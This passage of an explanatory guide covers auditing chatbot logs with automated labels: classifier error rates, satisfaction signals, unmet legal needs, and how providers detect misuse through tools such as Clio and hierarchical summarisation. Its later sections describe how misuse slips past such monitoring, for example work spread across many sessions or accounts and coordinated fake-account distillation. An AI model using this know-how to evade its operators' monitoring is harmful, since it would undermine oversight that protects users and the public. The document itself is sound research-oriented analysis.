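These error rates matter more when the category is rare. Suppose users seek legal guidance in 1% of 100,000 logged conversations. The classifier would find 940 of those 1,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 22,190 of the other 99,000. Only about 4% of its 23,130 flags would be right.

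| True share seeking guidance | Share flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 52.5% | 75% |
| 35% | 47.5% | 69% |
| 6% | 26.7% | 21% |
| 1% | 23.1% | 4% |

The 6% row is realistic for a broader category. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a million conversations sought personal guidance. With ModernBERT-large's error rates, a classifier would flag only 3.6 percentage points more of a log with that share than of a log with 1%.

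The formula could tell them apart only if the specificity were known more precisely. At the estimated specificity, a flagged share of 23.1% gives a prevalence of 1%. But that estimate comes from only 116 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from about .69 to .84. At .84 the same flagged share would mean a prevalence of about 9%, and at .69 the formula gives a negative number. Estimating prevalence to within half a percentage point would require checking more than 50,000 conversations that don't seek guidance. Reading samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations and weighting the results would take far less work.

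The 4% is probably too low for WildChat as a whole. Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately included many conversations about law, so the 116 contained hard cases such as quizzes on contract law. Most conversations in an ordinary log are poems, code and homework, which are much easier to tell from a request for legal guidance. If specificity were .99 and prevalence 1%, about 49% of flags would be right. The sensitivity estimate could be too high, since requests that Terra missed in its first screening were less likely to enter the sample.

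The flagged share also sets a lower limit on specificity. If a classifier flags 3% of a log, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 3% of the conversations outside the category. The filters behind Anthropic's 2.9% must therefore have a specificity of at least about .97, which the 100 hand-labelled conversations could not have established. But if the filters wrongly flagged 1% of the conversations outside the category, about a third of the conversations they kept would not belong in it.

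The correction can change a published finding. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that Expressing grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth of conversations or more in each of the four countries they studied. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the classifier's answers. Judged against those labels, the classifier found 78% of the Expressing conversations, but only 35% of its Expressing labels were correct. It therefore counted about 2.2 times as many Expressing conversations as there were (0.78/0.35), so a reported share of a fifth corrects to about 9%.

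They call their figure a noisy upper bound, but this estimate is noisy too. The published rates are consistent with about 40 conversations labelled Expressing, 14 of them correctly, so a few different judgements would change the result. The growth is harder to assess. Expressing really did grow several times over if the classifier was equally wrong every year, but if people had started to include more about themselves in ordinary requests, the growth would have been in false positives instead. Checking a hundred conversations from 2023 and a hundred from 2025 would help to distinguish these explanations.

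### When one model invents the labels and applies them

A model can also write the categories itself. An auditor might give it a thousand messages, ask for five kinds of intent, and then have it sort the rest of the log into those five. This is circular because the model applies the definitions as it understood them when it wrote them. It will therefore rarely find a message that doesn't fit, and its labels will be consistent whether or not they describe what users want.

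Shah and colleagues warn of this feedback loop and propose putting people into it at several points:

1. The researchers state what the categories are for, and the model drafts a small set with descriptions and examples. They repeat this on different samples and merge the drafts.
2. Two people independently label a few conversations with the draft categories. They discuss each disagreement with a senior researcher and add examples of what a category excludes.
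3. They repeat the second step on new conversations until most disagreements are gone.
4. The people and the model separately label a fresh set, with a third person's vote to settle disagreements.

Repeating the draft showed that a single list often omits advice. Shah and colleagues had three models each generate a list of five categories ten times. Information retrieval appeared in 29 of the 30 lists, but a category for advice or opinions appeared in only nine. An auditor using any of the other 21 could not have counted people seeking advice, and the results would not have revealed the gap.

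Checking a model's labels against a second model's is a weaker safeguard than checking them against a person's. GPT-4's labels agreed with those of two open models, Mistral and Hermes, with kappas of .63 and .57. Shah and colleagues regard this as indirect support for the categories. But models are trained on much of the same text and can misread a message in the same way, so their agreement could overstate how well the labels work.

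Shah and colleagues also relaxed their own procedure when they compared requests to Bing's search engine with requests to its chatbot. GPT-4 wrote new categories from 1,000 requests and then labelled those same requests. The researchers reviewed 100 of the labels, with GPT-4's answers already visible to them, and accepted 95. They then classified nearly 17,000 new requests without measuring agreement on them, though they recommend doing so to anyone who wants more assurance.

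Anthropic checked for missing categories by having Claude separately judge whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations marked significant, 86% also fell into one of the study's six categories. The rest often concerned medical information, dreams or the analysis of poems, which the study had meant to exclude. This is a sensible way to look for gaps, but Claude also assigned the categories, so if it doesn't recognise grief in a curt message, it will miss the grief both times.

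The legal study partly avoids the loop because its researchers adapted their topics from earlier legal research. But Terra helped develop the taxonomy, a model from the same family applied it, and the people who reviewed the labels saw that model's answers first.

### When the labelling model is replaced

An audit that runs for years will have to replace the model it started with. OpenAI reused the prompts from its 2025 study for the first Signals release, which covered July 2024 to December 2025. Keeping the wording fixed removes one source of false trends, but a new model can apply the same wording differently. GPT-4 and Hermes reached their kappa of .57 with identical instructions and conversations.

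Here is an invented service on which 10% of messages seek advice, before and after a change of model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | .90 | .95 |
| Specificity | .95 | .98 |
| Share flagged | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Share after correction | 10% | 10% |

The new model is better in both respects, but a chart of the flagged share will show advice falling by 2.2 points in the month of the switch. The correction removes this false drop only if the auditor measures both models' error rates on the same gold set. It also helps to run both models on one month's messages and read those whose labels changed. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the auditor can relabel earlier months with the new one if the messages still exist. Privacy rules may have required their deletion, so it is worth keeping the gold set for as long as those rules allow.

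Gold sets also go out of date as people make new kinds of request. Adding a hundred recent messages every few months would keep the test relevant, but the labellers' standards can change too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a coder labelling what players typed to an AI during a board game took a break partway through and afterwards applied the "Think Aloud" label by a different standard. When the coder later relabelled the first 65 messages, the two attempts agreed with a kappa of .40 for that label, compared with .84 to .96 for the others. Mixing some old messages in with the new ones, without telling the labeller which are which, would reveal such a shift before publication.

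## Reading the labels for unmet needs

Suppose that, after the checks, an auditor is confident that 1,000 people asked a service for advice about eviction last month. That figure measures demand. Some of the 1,000 probably got a good answer, and others already had a solicitor and wanted a second opinion. Request labels don't record whether the answers helped or whether people could have got help elsewhere, so the auditor has to find out both before calling any of this demand unmet need.

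*Working with AI* (2025), a study of Bing Copilot conversations, reports outcomes as well as frequency. It lists the work activities that people most often wanted help with, and it ranks activities by completion rate multiplied by the share of conversations in which Copilot could handle at least a moderate part of such work. An activity near the top of the first list and the bottom of the second would be a good place to start looking for unmet needs.

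### Three patterns to look for

- A common request that often gets a poor answer. If 2,000 people a month ask how to fill in a benefits form and a fifth of them get the steps for last year's form, the service has failed 400 people.
- A request that users keep rephrasing. Someone who asks "Can they evict me?", then "Can they evict me if I have a lease?" and then "Can a landlord end a lease early?" may be getting the same general answer each time.
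- A request the service was not built for. Frank Bold told people that its tool couldn't draft documents, but some of them may have needed a letter more than an explanation. Turning such requests down can be right, and they are still evidence of what people lack.

A table of request types and their failure rates shows which common requests get poor answers. To find requests that users rephrased, the auditor needs the messages in order. To find requests outside the service's purpose, the auditor has to read the refusals and the "other" category, which auditors are tempted to delete as off-topic.

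### What people type after a poor answer

Kim, Choi and colleagues studied follow-up messages to Cue:, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. They first gave 72 people search tasks, such as finding a dishwasher for about $500, and sorted 250 of the resulting exchanges by hand, each consisting of a query, the reply and the next query. From these they identified seven motives for continuing a conversation and 11 kinds of follow-up.

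GPT-4 then applied the scheme to 2,061 tuples from real use in early 2024. On 247 lab tuples set aside for testing, it had matched the human label 74% of the time for motives and 71% for kinds of follow-up. That agreement is high enough to compare broad groups but too low to rely on the labels for any single conversation.

Evaluators had rated how well each reply satisfied the query. Ratings were lower when the user went on to restate the question, exclude something, swap one condition for another, or criticise the reply, as when one user pointed out that the subject was dishwashers, not Galaxy tablets. Restated questions tended to follow replies that contained too little information.

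Neither narrowing a question nor asking for more about something in the reply stood out in this way. A person who asks about dishwashers and then about LG dishwashers may just be continuing their search, so counting every follow-up as a failure would underrate a useful assistant.

Kim and colleagues had eight trained evaluators give the ratings instead of the users, and they acknowledge that the users might have disagreed. They also removed 239 of their initial 2,300 tuples, in which the evaluators either couldn't tell what the user wanted or judged the reply a complete failure. An auditor looking for unmet needs should read those 239 first.

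Rules for labelling follow-up messages are hard to write. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' prompts, has three labels: satisfied, unsatisfied and cannot judge. "Perfect, now can you add comments to that function?" counts as satisfied. A new error caused by the assistant's last suggestion counts as unsatisfied, but an error message pasted without comment counts as "cannot judge". Developers often paste errors without comment, so the labeller has to work out what caused them.

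Another of its rules treats an apology from the assistant as a sign that the user was unhappy. The user may well have been, but assistants also apologise to people who are mistaken. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, one student told ChatGPT it was wrong, citing a friend's score of 84 out of 100, but the friend could have lost marks on that question.

Even a fair complaint may concern only the person who made it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used one model to find corrections, complaints and rephrasings in public chatbot conversations, and another to classify whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The second model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A person checked 165 of these classifications and accepted 86% of them.

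The rest include cases where a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't a bad answer to the original question. The auditor can record "vegan" as a constraint set late, and if many users state their diet late, the assistant should ask about it before suggesting recipes.

### Silence, refusals and ratings

Many users send one message and leave, and the log looks the same whether they got what they wanted or gave up.

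The last messages before a user stops replying can help show whether the assistant failed. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* found that messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop using the assistant, so it is reasonable to suspect a failure when a conversation ends with a complaint. Students also tended to finish a subject by saying how sure they felt about it, but a student can feel sure of a wrong answer.

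*WildFeedback* (2024) has a category for conversations that end well, but it requires the user to end "on a positive note", and many satisfied users leave without comment. An auditor should count silence after an ordinary answer as unknown, because counting it as success would make the assistant look good on requests that users abandoned.

Refusals are easier to find because the assistant writes them, usually in stock phrases. Searching for them is a good way to discover requests the service wasn't built for. The search misses conversations where the assistant agrees to help but gives only general remarks, or where it neither answers nor asks what the user needs, as often happened with the long but uninformative messages in Baek and colleagues' study.

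Ratings come directly from users, but only from those who click. Asking for ratings more often can lower satisfaction, according to earlier evidence cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). A thumbs-down also doesn't show what the person needed. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which examines the feedback features of chatbots, argues that companies should instead discuss with different groups of the public what the models are for. That would at least let people ask for something the service doesn't offer.

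### How much the next message reveals

The user's next message helps a classifier tell whether the user was satisfied with a chatbot's reply, but it helps less with ordinary users than early results suggested. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that read only the conversation and the reply was about 75% accurate, and adding the next message raised its accuracy to about 95%. The people in that dataset had to write feedback whenever they saw a bad reply. On conversations with ordinary users, who didn't have to give feedback, the next message raised a similar score only from 65 to 71.

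Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using 107 English conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. The classifiers had to pick out the user messages that came straight after a marked reply, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. They were scored on the share of flagged messages that did follow a marked reply, averaged over settings from strict to lenient, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

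| What the classifier read | Small fine-tuned model (BERT-small) | GPT-5.1, definitions only |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% |

Even at 33%, about two flags in three would be wrong. For BERT-small, the user's message was hardly more informative than the reply it followed, and a one-point gap means nothing with so few conversations. GPT-5.1 improved with the user's message but got worse when it also saw the reply. Saito and colleagues suggest that models mistake a change of subject for annoyance. In their example, the assistant explains how to write a search function, and the user, who isn't dissatisfied, sends a single line of code as the next message.

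One message that did follow a marked reply was a single word, "SHORTER". The user had asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches and thought the draft was too long. An auditor using the scheme for constraints would correctly record this as a length limit set in a later message, but it was also a complaint. Newer models may detect more of these complaints, though some dissatisfied users give no sign that they are unhappy.

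Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve a model with feedback from WildChat and LMSYS. Using the content of the feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is good and the tests are at fault. They had models revise responses from real conversations with and without the user's complaint. The larger model addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when shown it and 70% when not. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26% of cases.

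They then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better without showing it the complaint. It chose the revision with the fix 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller model's. If that is right, an auditor can't rely on a model to grade answers from the request alone, because it may pass an answer that the user had good reason to reject.

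The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. On real conversations, a person and the model agreed only weakly about whether a revision had addressed the complaint (a kappa of .24), so some of the revisions labeled as fixes may not have resolved the problem.

An auditor can still use follow-ups to choose which conversations to read. A safer way to estimate the failure rate is to ask a random sample of users, a day or two later, whether they got what they needed, and to have someone read those users' conversations. Comparing the users' answers with the follow-up signals would also show how reliable the signals are on that service.

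### OpenAI's interaction-quality label

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT inferred satisfaction on a very large scale by using a model to label each interaction Good, Bad or Unknown based on the user's next message. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the study, reports that Good interactions outnumbered Bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025.

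| Topic | Good interactions for each Bad one | Bad share, ignoring Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All topics, July 2025 | More than 4 | Under 20% |
| Self-expression | More than 7 | Under 13% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 27% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 37% |

Asking did better than both Doing and Expressing. Users' own ratings also favoured Asking, according to a passage from the study quoted by National Review. Solveo concludes that ChatGPT works best when people want explanations or guidance.

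The comparison between Asking and Doing has a bias that more data won't remove. People who ask for code find out within minutes if it doesn't run and come back to complain, but people who ask about their rights may not learn that the answer was wrong until they are in court, if they learn it at all. Asking would then get better scores than Doing even if the answers were equally poor. Users' own ratings don't correct this bias, because they depend on the same limited knowledge.

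The topics may also explain part of the gap. Multimedia requests, which were mostly Doing, had the worst ratio, perhaps because people are particular about pictures.

The label is also very noisy, since two people applying it agreed barely more often than chance would predict. In a sample this large, a steady amount of noise would blur the differences between categories but not reverse them. A trend over time is less reliable, because the mix of users changed between late 2024 and July 2025. If newer users were more polite or less inclined to argue with a machine, the ratio would have risen even if the answers had not improved.

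The Asking label covers requests for facts as well as advice, so its good score could hide poor results for people deciding whether to leave a job or contest an eviction.

### What advice-seekers received

Legal advice is a good test of whether satisfied users were well served, because experts can judge it. Escher and colleagues asked chatbots for legal advice using 65 court cases about people who had received legal help from someone unqualified to give it. They retold each case in the victim's voice and followed it with three requests of the kind the court had ruled on. They also checked whether the chatbots referred people to a lawyer.

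81.0% of responses suggested consulting a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, and 61.5% did so firmly. The rate varied from 96.0% for one of Google's small open models to 38.8% for an OpenAI chat model. For 22 of the 23 models, the second reply in a conversation was less likely than the first to include a referral, typically by about 13 percentage points. People who ask several questions are presumably in more trouble than people who ask one, so they may not get a referral when they need it more.

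Escher and colleagues write that newer models refer people to lawyers less often. That trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077 in a one-sided test for a decrease). The evidence that newer models give more legal advice is much stronger (p = 0.0038).

Refusals would be a misleading measure of unmet need. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, gave legal advice about 36 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped a rule against giving the impression of specific legal advice, though the models also differ in other ways. An auditor who counted every reply without advice as a failure would record a large improvement, whether or not the advice was good.

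The attorneys who reviewed a sample often thought that answering the question as asked didn't meet the user's need. In one foreclosure case, the homeowner asked how to stop a sheriff's sale. Several chatbots, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested steps that would halt the sale, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney said it was most important to understand the homeowner's finances and whether alternatives to foreclosure existed. A delay might be worthwhile only if it gave the owner time to sell the house for more.

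A homeowner who received that bankruptcy advice would probably have been grateful and might have replied "Thank you, how do I file?", which any of the schemes above would label as satisfied. Users can report that an answer missed their question, but they would have trouble noticing that they asked the wrong question. For requests with serious consequences, experts therefore have to estimate the failure rate by reading a random sample of conversations, including those that ended in thanks.

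### Whether help existed elsewhere

A log rarely shows what other help a person had, so researchers have to ask. JUSTICE, a British law-reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab did so in a study reported in JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. They surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity.

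Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although both groups had disputes about equally often. The researchers invited the 233 to share their conversations, and 77 did.

Many of the conversations were about faulty goods, rented homes or jobs. People most often asked about their rights and options. They also asked for drafts, or for improvements to complaints they had already written. One person asked for a phone script after a bailiff contacted them about council tax on a home they had left months earlier. Some people were frightened and wanted reassurance.

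Several users already had lawyers. One pasted an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another was unhappy that the solicitor handling a property purchase had used Google Maps to check the height of a building.

Two-thirds of the people invited did not share a conversation, and JUSTICE warns of a selection effect. People may have held back their most private conversations, or the ones in which the chatbot disappointed them. The 77 conversations are therefore good evidence that these needs exist, but not a reliable measure of how common each one is. This selection effect doesn't apply to the 16.3% figure, which comes from the survey.

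Only 6% of chatbot users in the survey had relied on the chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources, such as family, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else who had a dispute. Chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline.

The survey doesn't establish JUSTICE's conclusion that people were getting help they "evidently could not obtain elsewhere", or its claim that the conversations are an unusually direct record of unmet legal need. Someone who has a chatbot translate a solicitor's email has a solicitor they could have asked. They may have found asking slow, expensive or embarrassing, which is a real need, but solicitors would meet it by communicating more clearly. Someone who tried four sources may have found them all useless or may just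 be thorough. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews, which could distinguish these cases.

It also raises the concern that women, older people and the unemployed are falling further behind, because chatbot users were more often young, male and employed. But people who hadn't used a chatbot saw solicitors more often, and the study didn't examine the quality of the chatbots' replies or how the disputes ended, so it is still unclear whether those people are missing out.

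### Ranking the needs

In this invented example, an advice charity's assistant received 10,000 requests in a month, each from a different person. Experts read 100 conversations of each type to estimate how often the assistant failed. Staff then contacted people it had failed and asked whether they had found help elsewhere.

| Request | Requests | Failure rate | Failed requests | Found no other help | Unmet needs |
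|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an official letter | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Draft a letter | 2,900 | 10% | 290 | 20% | 58 |
| Give the steps for a benefits form | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Advise on an eviction | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Phone an office for the user | 100 | 95% | 95 | 80% | 76 |
| Total | 10,000 | 13% | 1,285 | 34% | 434 |

Explaining letters ranks first by demand, benefits forms rank first by failures, and eviction advice ranks first by unmet need. Phone calls are only 1% of requests but rank third in the last column. The real demand for calls is probably higher than the requests show, because people stop asking once they learn that the assistant can't make them.

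Some of these positions are uncertain. With 100 conversations read for each type, the failure rate could be from about 21% to 39% for eviction advice and from about 12% to 28% for benefits forms. That means 210 to 390 failures for eviction advice and 240 to 560 for benefits forms, so the charity can't be sure which type has more failures. Reading 400 conversations of each type would be roughly enough to tell.

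The last column also gives every need equal weight. Most people would consider losing a home more serious than a delayed benefits form, and the charity may want to weight the figures accordingly. If it does, it should publish the unweighted figures too, because the weights are a matter of judgement.

The table leaves out people who never asked the assistant. Suppose 5,000 tenants in the area received an eviction notice that month, including the 1,000 who asked the assistant about theirs. If half of the other 4,000 had no help, the log is missing 2,000 people with an unmet need, about 11 times the 180 in the table. A better model could reduce the 180 without helping any of those 2,000.

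In JUSTICE's survey, about five in six people with a legal dispute had not used a chatbot for it. The survey was online, so it missed people without internet access, and it could count only disputes people recognised and reported. To find the missing tenants, the charity would have to check court records of eviction cases or send someone to talk to people in the waiting room.

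## Reading the labels for misuse

Someone planning a fraud has reason to hide it from the assistant, while someone with an unmet need has little reason to hide theirs. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), the biggest challenge for companies trying to stop new threats is telling malicious users' queries from ordinary ones. Request labels alone can't separate the two, because they don't record motives.

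### One request, several motives

The same label can cover both harmless requests and misuse. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "write a text message from a delivery company saying a parcel is on hold until the customer pays a small fee." The user could be a student preparing a talk about scams, a novelist writing a chapter, a security worker planning a staff exercise, or a fraudster who will send the message to strangers. A labeller would record the same task request in all four cases. Similarly, "How do banks spot unusual transfers?" is a request for information whether a criminal or a worried customer asks it. "Should I accept gift cards as payment?" is a request for advice that could come from a swindler or from someone a swindler is about to cheat.

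Recording the reasons users give helps only a little in detecting misuse, because a fraudster can claim to be writing a novel. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that users who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated, so a search for such statements will mostly find careless users.

Output constraints can be just as uninformative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a group that posed as hiring managers to defraud job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The group pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to make it sound like a native speaker's. Honest job applicants presumably make the same request with the same style constraint every day.

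Some users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's 2026 report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so even an honest answer about their purpose would have been misleading. The report also describes two researchers who used Claude to design venom and toxin molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic doesn't claim that either researcher intended harm. It banned both for using Claude from a region where it isn't available.

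A provider can therefore enforce some of its rules without knowing a user's motive. An auditor should count broken rules separately from attempts to harm people, because the first count will be much more reliable.

### Patterns across many requests

Labels are more useful when an auditor compares many requests. A sudden rise in one type of request is a plausible sign of misuse, but there is little evidence for this. The closest example is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese AI labs of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax, one of the three labs, moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it saw this shift during MiniMax's campaign, but does not present it as how it found the campaign.

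Broad labels would also hide most rises. Suppose users ask an assistant to write 20,000 emails and text messages a day, and a fraud ring adds 500 that pose as a delivery company. The total rises by 2.5%, which ordinary variation between weekdays could easily hide. If the auditor has a narrower label for such messages and it normally applies to 40 a day, the ring raises the count to 540. A large employer's training exercise could have the same effect, so the auditor can use the rise only to choose which requests to read.

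Identical constraints from many accounts are a better-supported sign of misuse. Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt the labs used, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such prompt would be unremarkable, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

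In a smaller example from the 2026 misuse report, one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake political news. A program requested the same batch of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts each time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches, or three to four per account, so the volume from any one account would hardly have stood out. Anthropic lists the fixed format among the operation's identifying features but credits its internal investigations with finding the accounts. The format may have been useful only afterwards, for recognising the same person's new accounts.

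Repeated constraints can also come from an innocent template, such as a prompt that a teacher gives to a whole class.

The least tested sign of misuse is a mismatch between a user's stated purpose and the output they request. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau said that some German-made magnetic sensors were for civilian biomedical work. The same account had Claude write briefings that openly discussed avoiding European trade controls. Anthropic's investigators compared the stated use of each purchase with the use they thought likely, but they had the whole account to read. The individual requests, for price quotes and supplier lists, looked mundane.

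Honest users also produce mismatches between the facts they state and the outputs they request. A secretary may write as the managing director, or a parent may ask a ten-year-old's homework question. An auditor who has recorded stated facts and requested outputs separately could search for mismatches, then have someone read a random sample of the accounts found. Without this check, the auditor wouldn't know how many of those accounts belong to honest users.

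### How Clio groups conversations

All of these patterns require someone to know which requests belong together. In December 2024, Anthropic described a tool called Clio that finds groups without a fixed list of request types. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out how it works:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details. A program records simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
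2. **Embed.** Software converts one of the written answers into an embedding, so that conversations with similar answers have similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands. It places each conversation in the group whose average is closest.
4. **Summarise.** Claude reads a sample of the answers from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
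5. **Suppress.** Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example. Another model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that reveal private information.
6. **Arrange.** Claude places similar groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.

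The cost was low even with the models of 2024, at an estimated $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Details disappear as conversations are grouped under broader labels. In one conversation from the public WildChat collection, a user asked why a team in an online game would want to play ranked matches while the top teams were online, and ruled out generic reasons. The model's summary kept that constraint, but the title of the conversation's group mentioned only gaming strategies and rankings, and the broadest heading was about creating and analysing media and entertainment.

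The question asked in Clio's first step determines which conversations are grouped together, so the groups won't necessarily show that many accounts set the same constraint. Tamkin and colleagues mention asking about the user's prompting style instead of the topic, which should group similarly worded requests.

Clio was less accurate on harmful material. It assigned 94% of about 19,500 invented conversations about ordinary subjects to the correct broad topic, compared with 84% of a similar number about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude's evasiveness and overlap between the harmful topics explain part of the difference.

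People also checked 200 of the summaries from the first step and judged 96% accurate. The errors were mostly in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. That bias helps in a search for misuse, but in a count of ordinary use it could make harmful subjects look more common than they are.

### What Clio found

Clio revealed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to abuse the service, and removed them.

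Many accounts in another group used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't usually ban people for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

These cases are good evidence that grouping similar requests can expose coordination that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of the attempts varied enough in format that a simple search for matching text would have missed them. But they don't report how many suspicious groups turned out to be innocent, so we can't tell from these cases how reliable the method is.

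Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Claude rated each of 500,000 randomly chosen conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For each group of conversations, the researchers compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

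Where the two disagreed, the researchers looked for mistakes:

| Group of conversations | What the classifiers did | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| CVs and job applications | Often flagged them | False alarm |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Flagged several groups | False alarm |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged them | False alarm |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often failed to flag them | Missed |
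| Novels with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged 60% | Some missed |
| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | Some missed |

Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in CVs made them look like attempts to track someone. If so, people who shared more about themselves were more likely to be flagged, although they had done nothing wrong.

Some of the conversations outside the 31% may have been harmless, so the classifiers didn't necessarily miss all of them. The comparison also treats Claude's concern score as correct. When people scored 200 conversations, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. But half of those conversations had already been flagged, and strong agreement is easier to reach with so many suspected cases than in ordinary traffic. The table is useful for finding possible errors, but someone still has to read the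 conversations to confirm them.

### How providers say they find misuse

Tools for studying usage have contributed to at least some enforcement. In its 2025 report, Anthropic writes that Clio, classifiers and a method called hierarchical summarisation let it detect and investigate the cases described, including the recruitment fraud and a business that ran over 100 political bot accounts on social media. Anthropic doesn't say which tools it used for which cases, so Clio may have found some of them or only helped staff understand them.

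Hierarchical summarisation works on one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic used it when Claude first became able to operate a computer. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

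A model first summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens. It then analyzes hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and generates a report on the overall pattern of use, possible harms and how serious they appear. Reviewers read the exchanges cited in the report and a random sample of the user's other exchanges before deciding whether the user has broken a rule.

The method flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not list that harm. People rated 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough for judging harm. Sumers and colleagues also compared the reports on whole users with reviewers' decisions but gave no error rates, which would be better evidence of how often the method flags the wrong person.

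More recent reports describe detection in broader terms. For its cyber cases, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and investigators' work. Its overview page, *Threat Intelligence*, also lists tips from partners and public sources. The September 2026 report mostly credits "internal detections" or "internal investigations". These could include usage labels, but the report doesn't show that labels were used.

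One investigation the report describes began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and resist immunity. Another concerned a network of about 70 fake news sites, several of which had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. That clue was on the public web, so labelling Claude's log would not have revealed it.

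Anthropic also searched by institution instead of by request. In 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even a search that started with suspicious users found mostly innocent work.

OpenAI also credits its investigators. *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the company's June 2025 report, which describes AI as a "force multiplier" for expert teams. It is unclear from that phrase whether the teams use labels such as Asking and Doing. Those labels would help little, since requests for a fraudulent email and a birthday invitation both count as Doing.

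The public evidence therefore supports using groups of similar conversations and summaries of each user's activity to find misuse. It doesn't show that a fixed set of request labels has caught anyone misusing an assistant.

### Sessions, accounts and agents

Misuse often extends beyond the unit an auditor labels, such as a single session. A weapons team in northern Yemen spread its work over many sessions, and Anthropic reports that no single session revealed the team's full purpose. An auditor labelling one session at a time could have recorded much of the work as ordinary programming.

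Labelling whole accounts would help, but an account doesn't always correspond to one person. One person ran the fake news operation in Bangladesh through 29 accounts. In another case, one account carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. A summary of that account would have mixed one customer's virus research with the other customers' requests.

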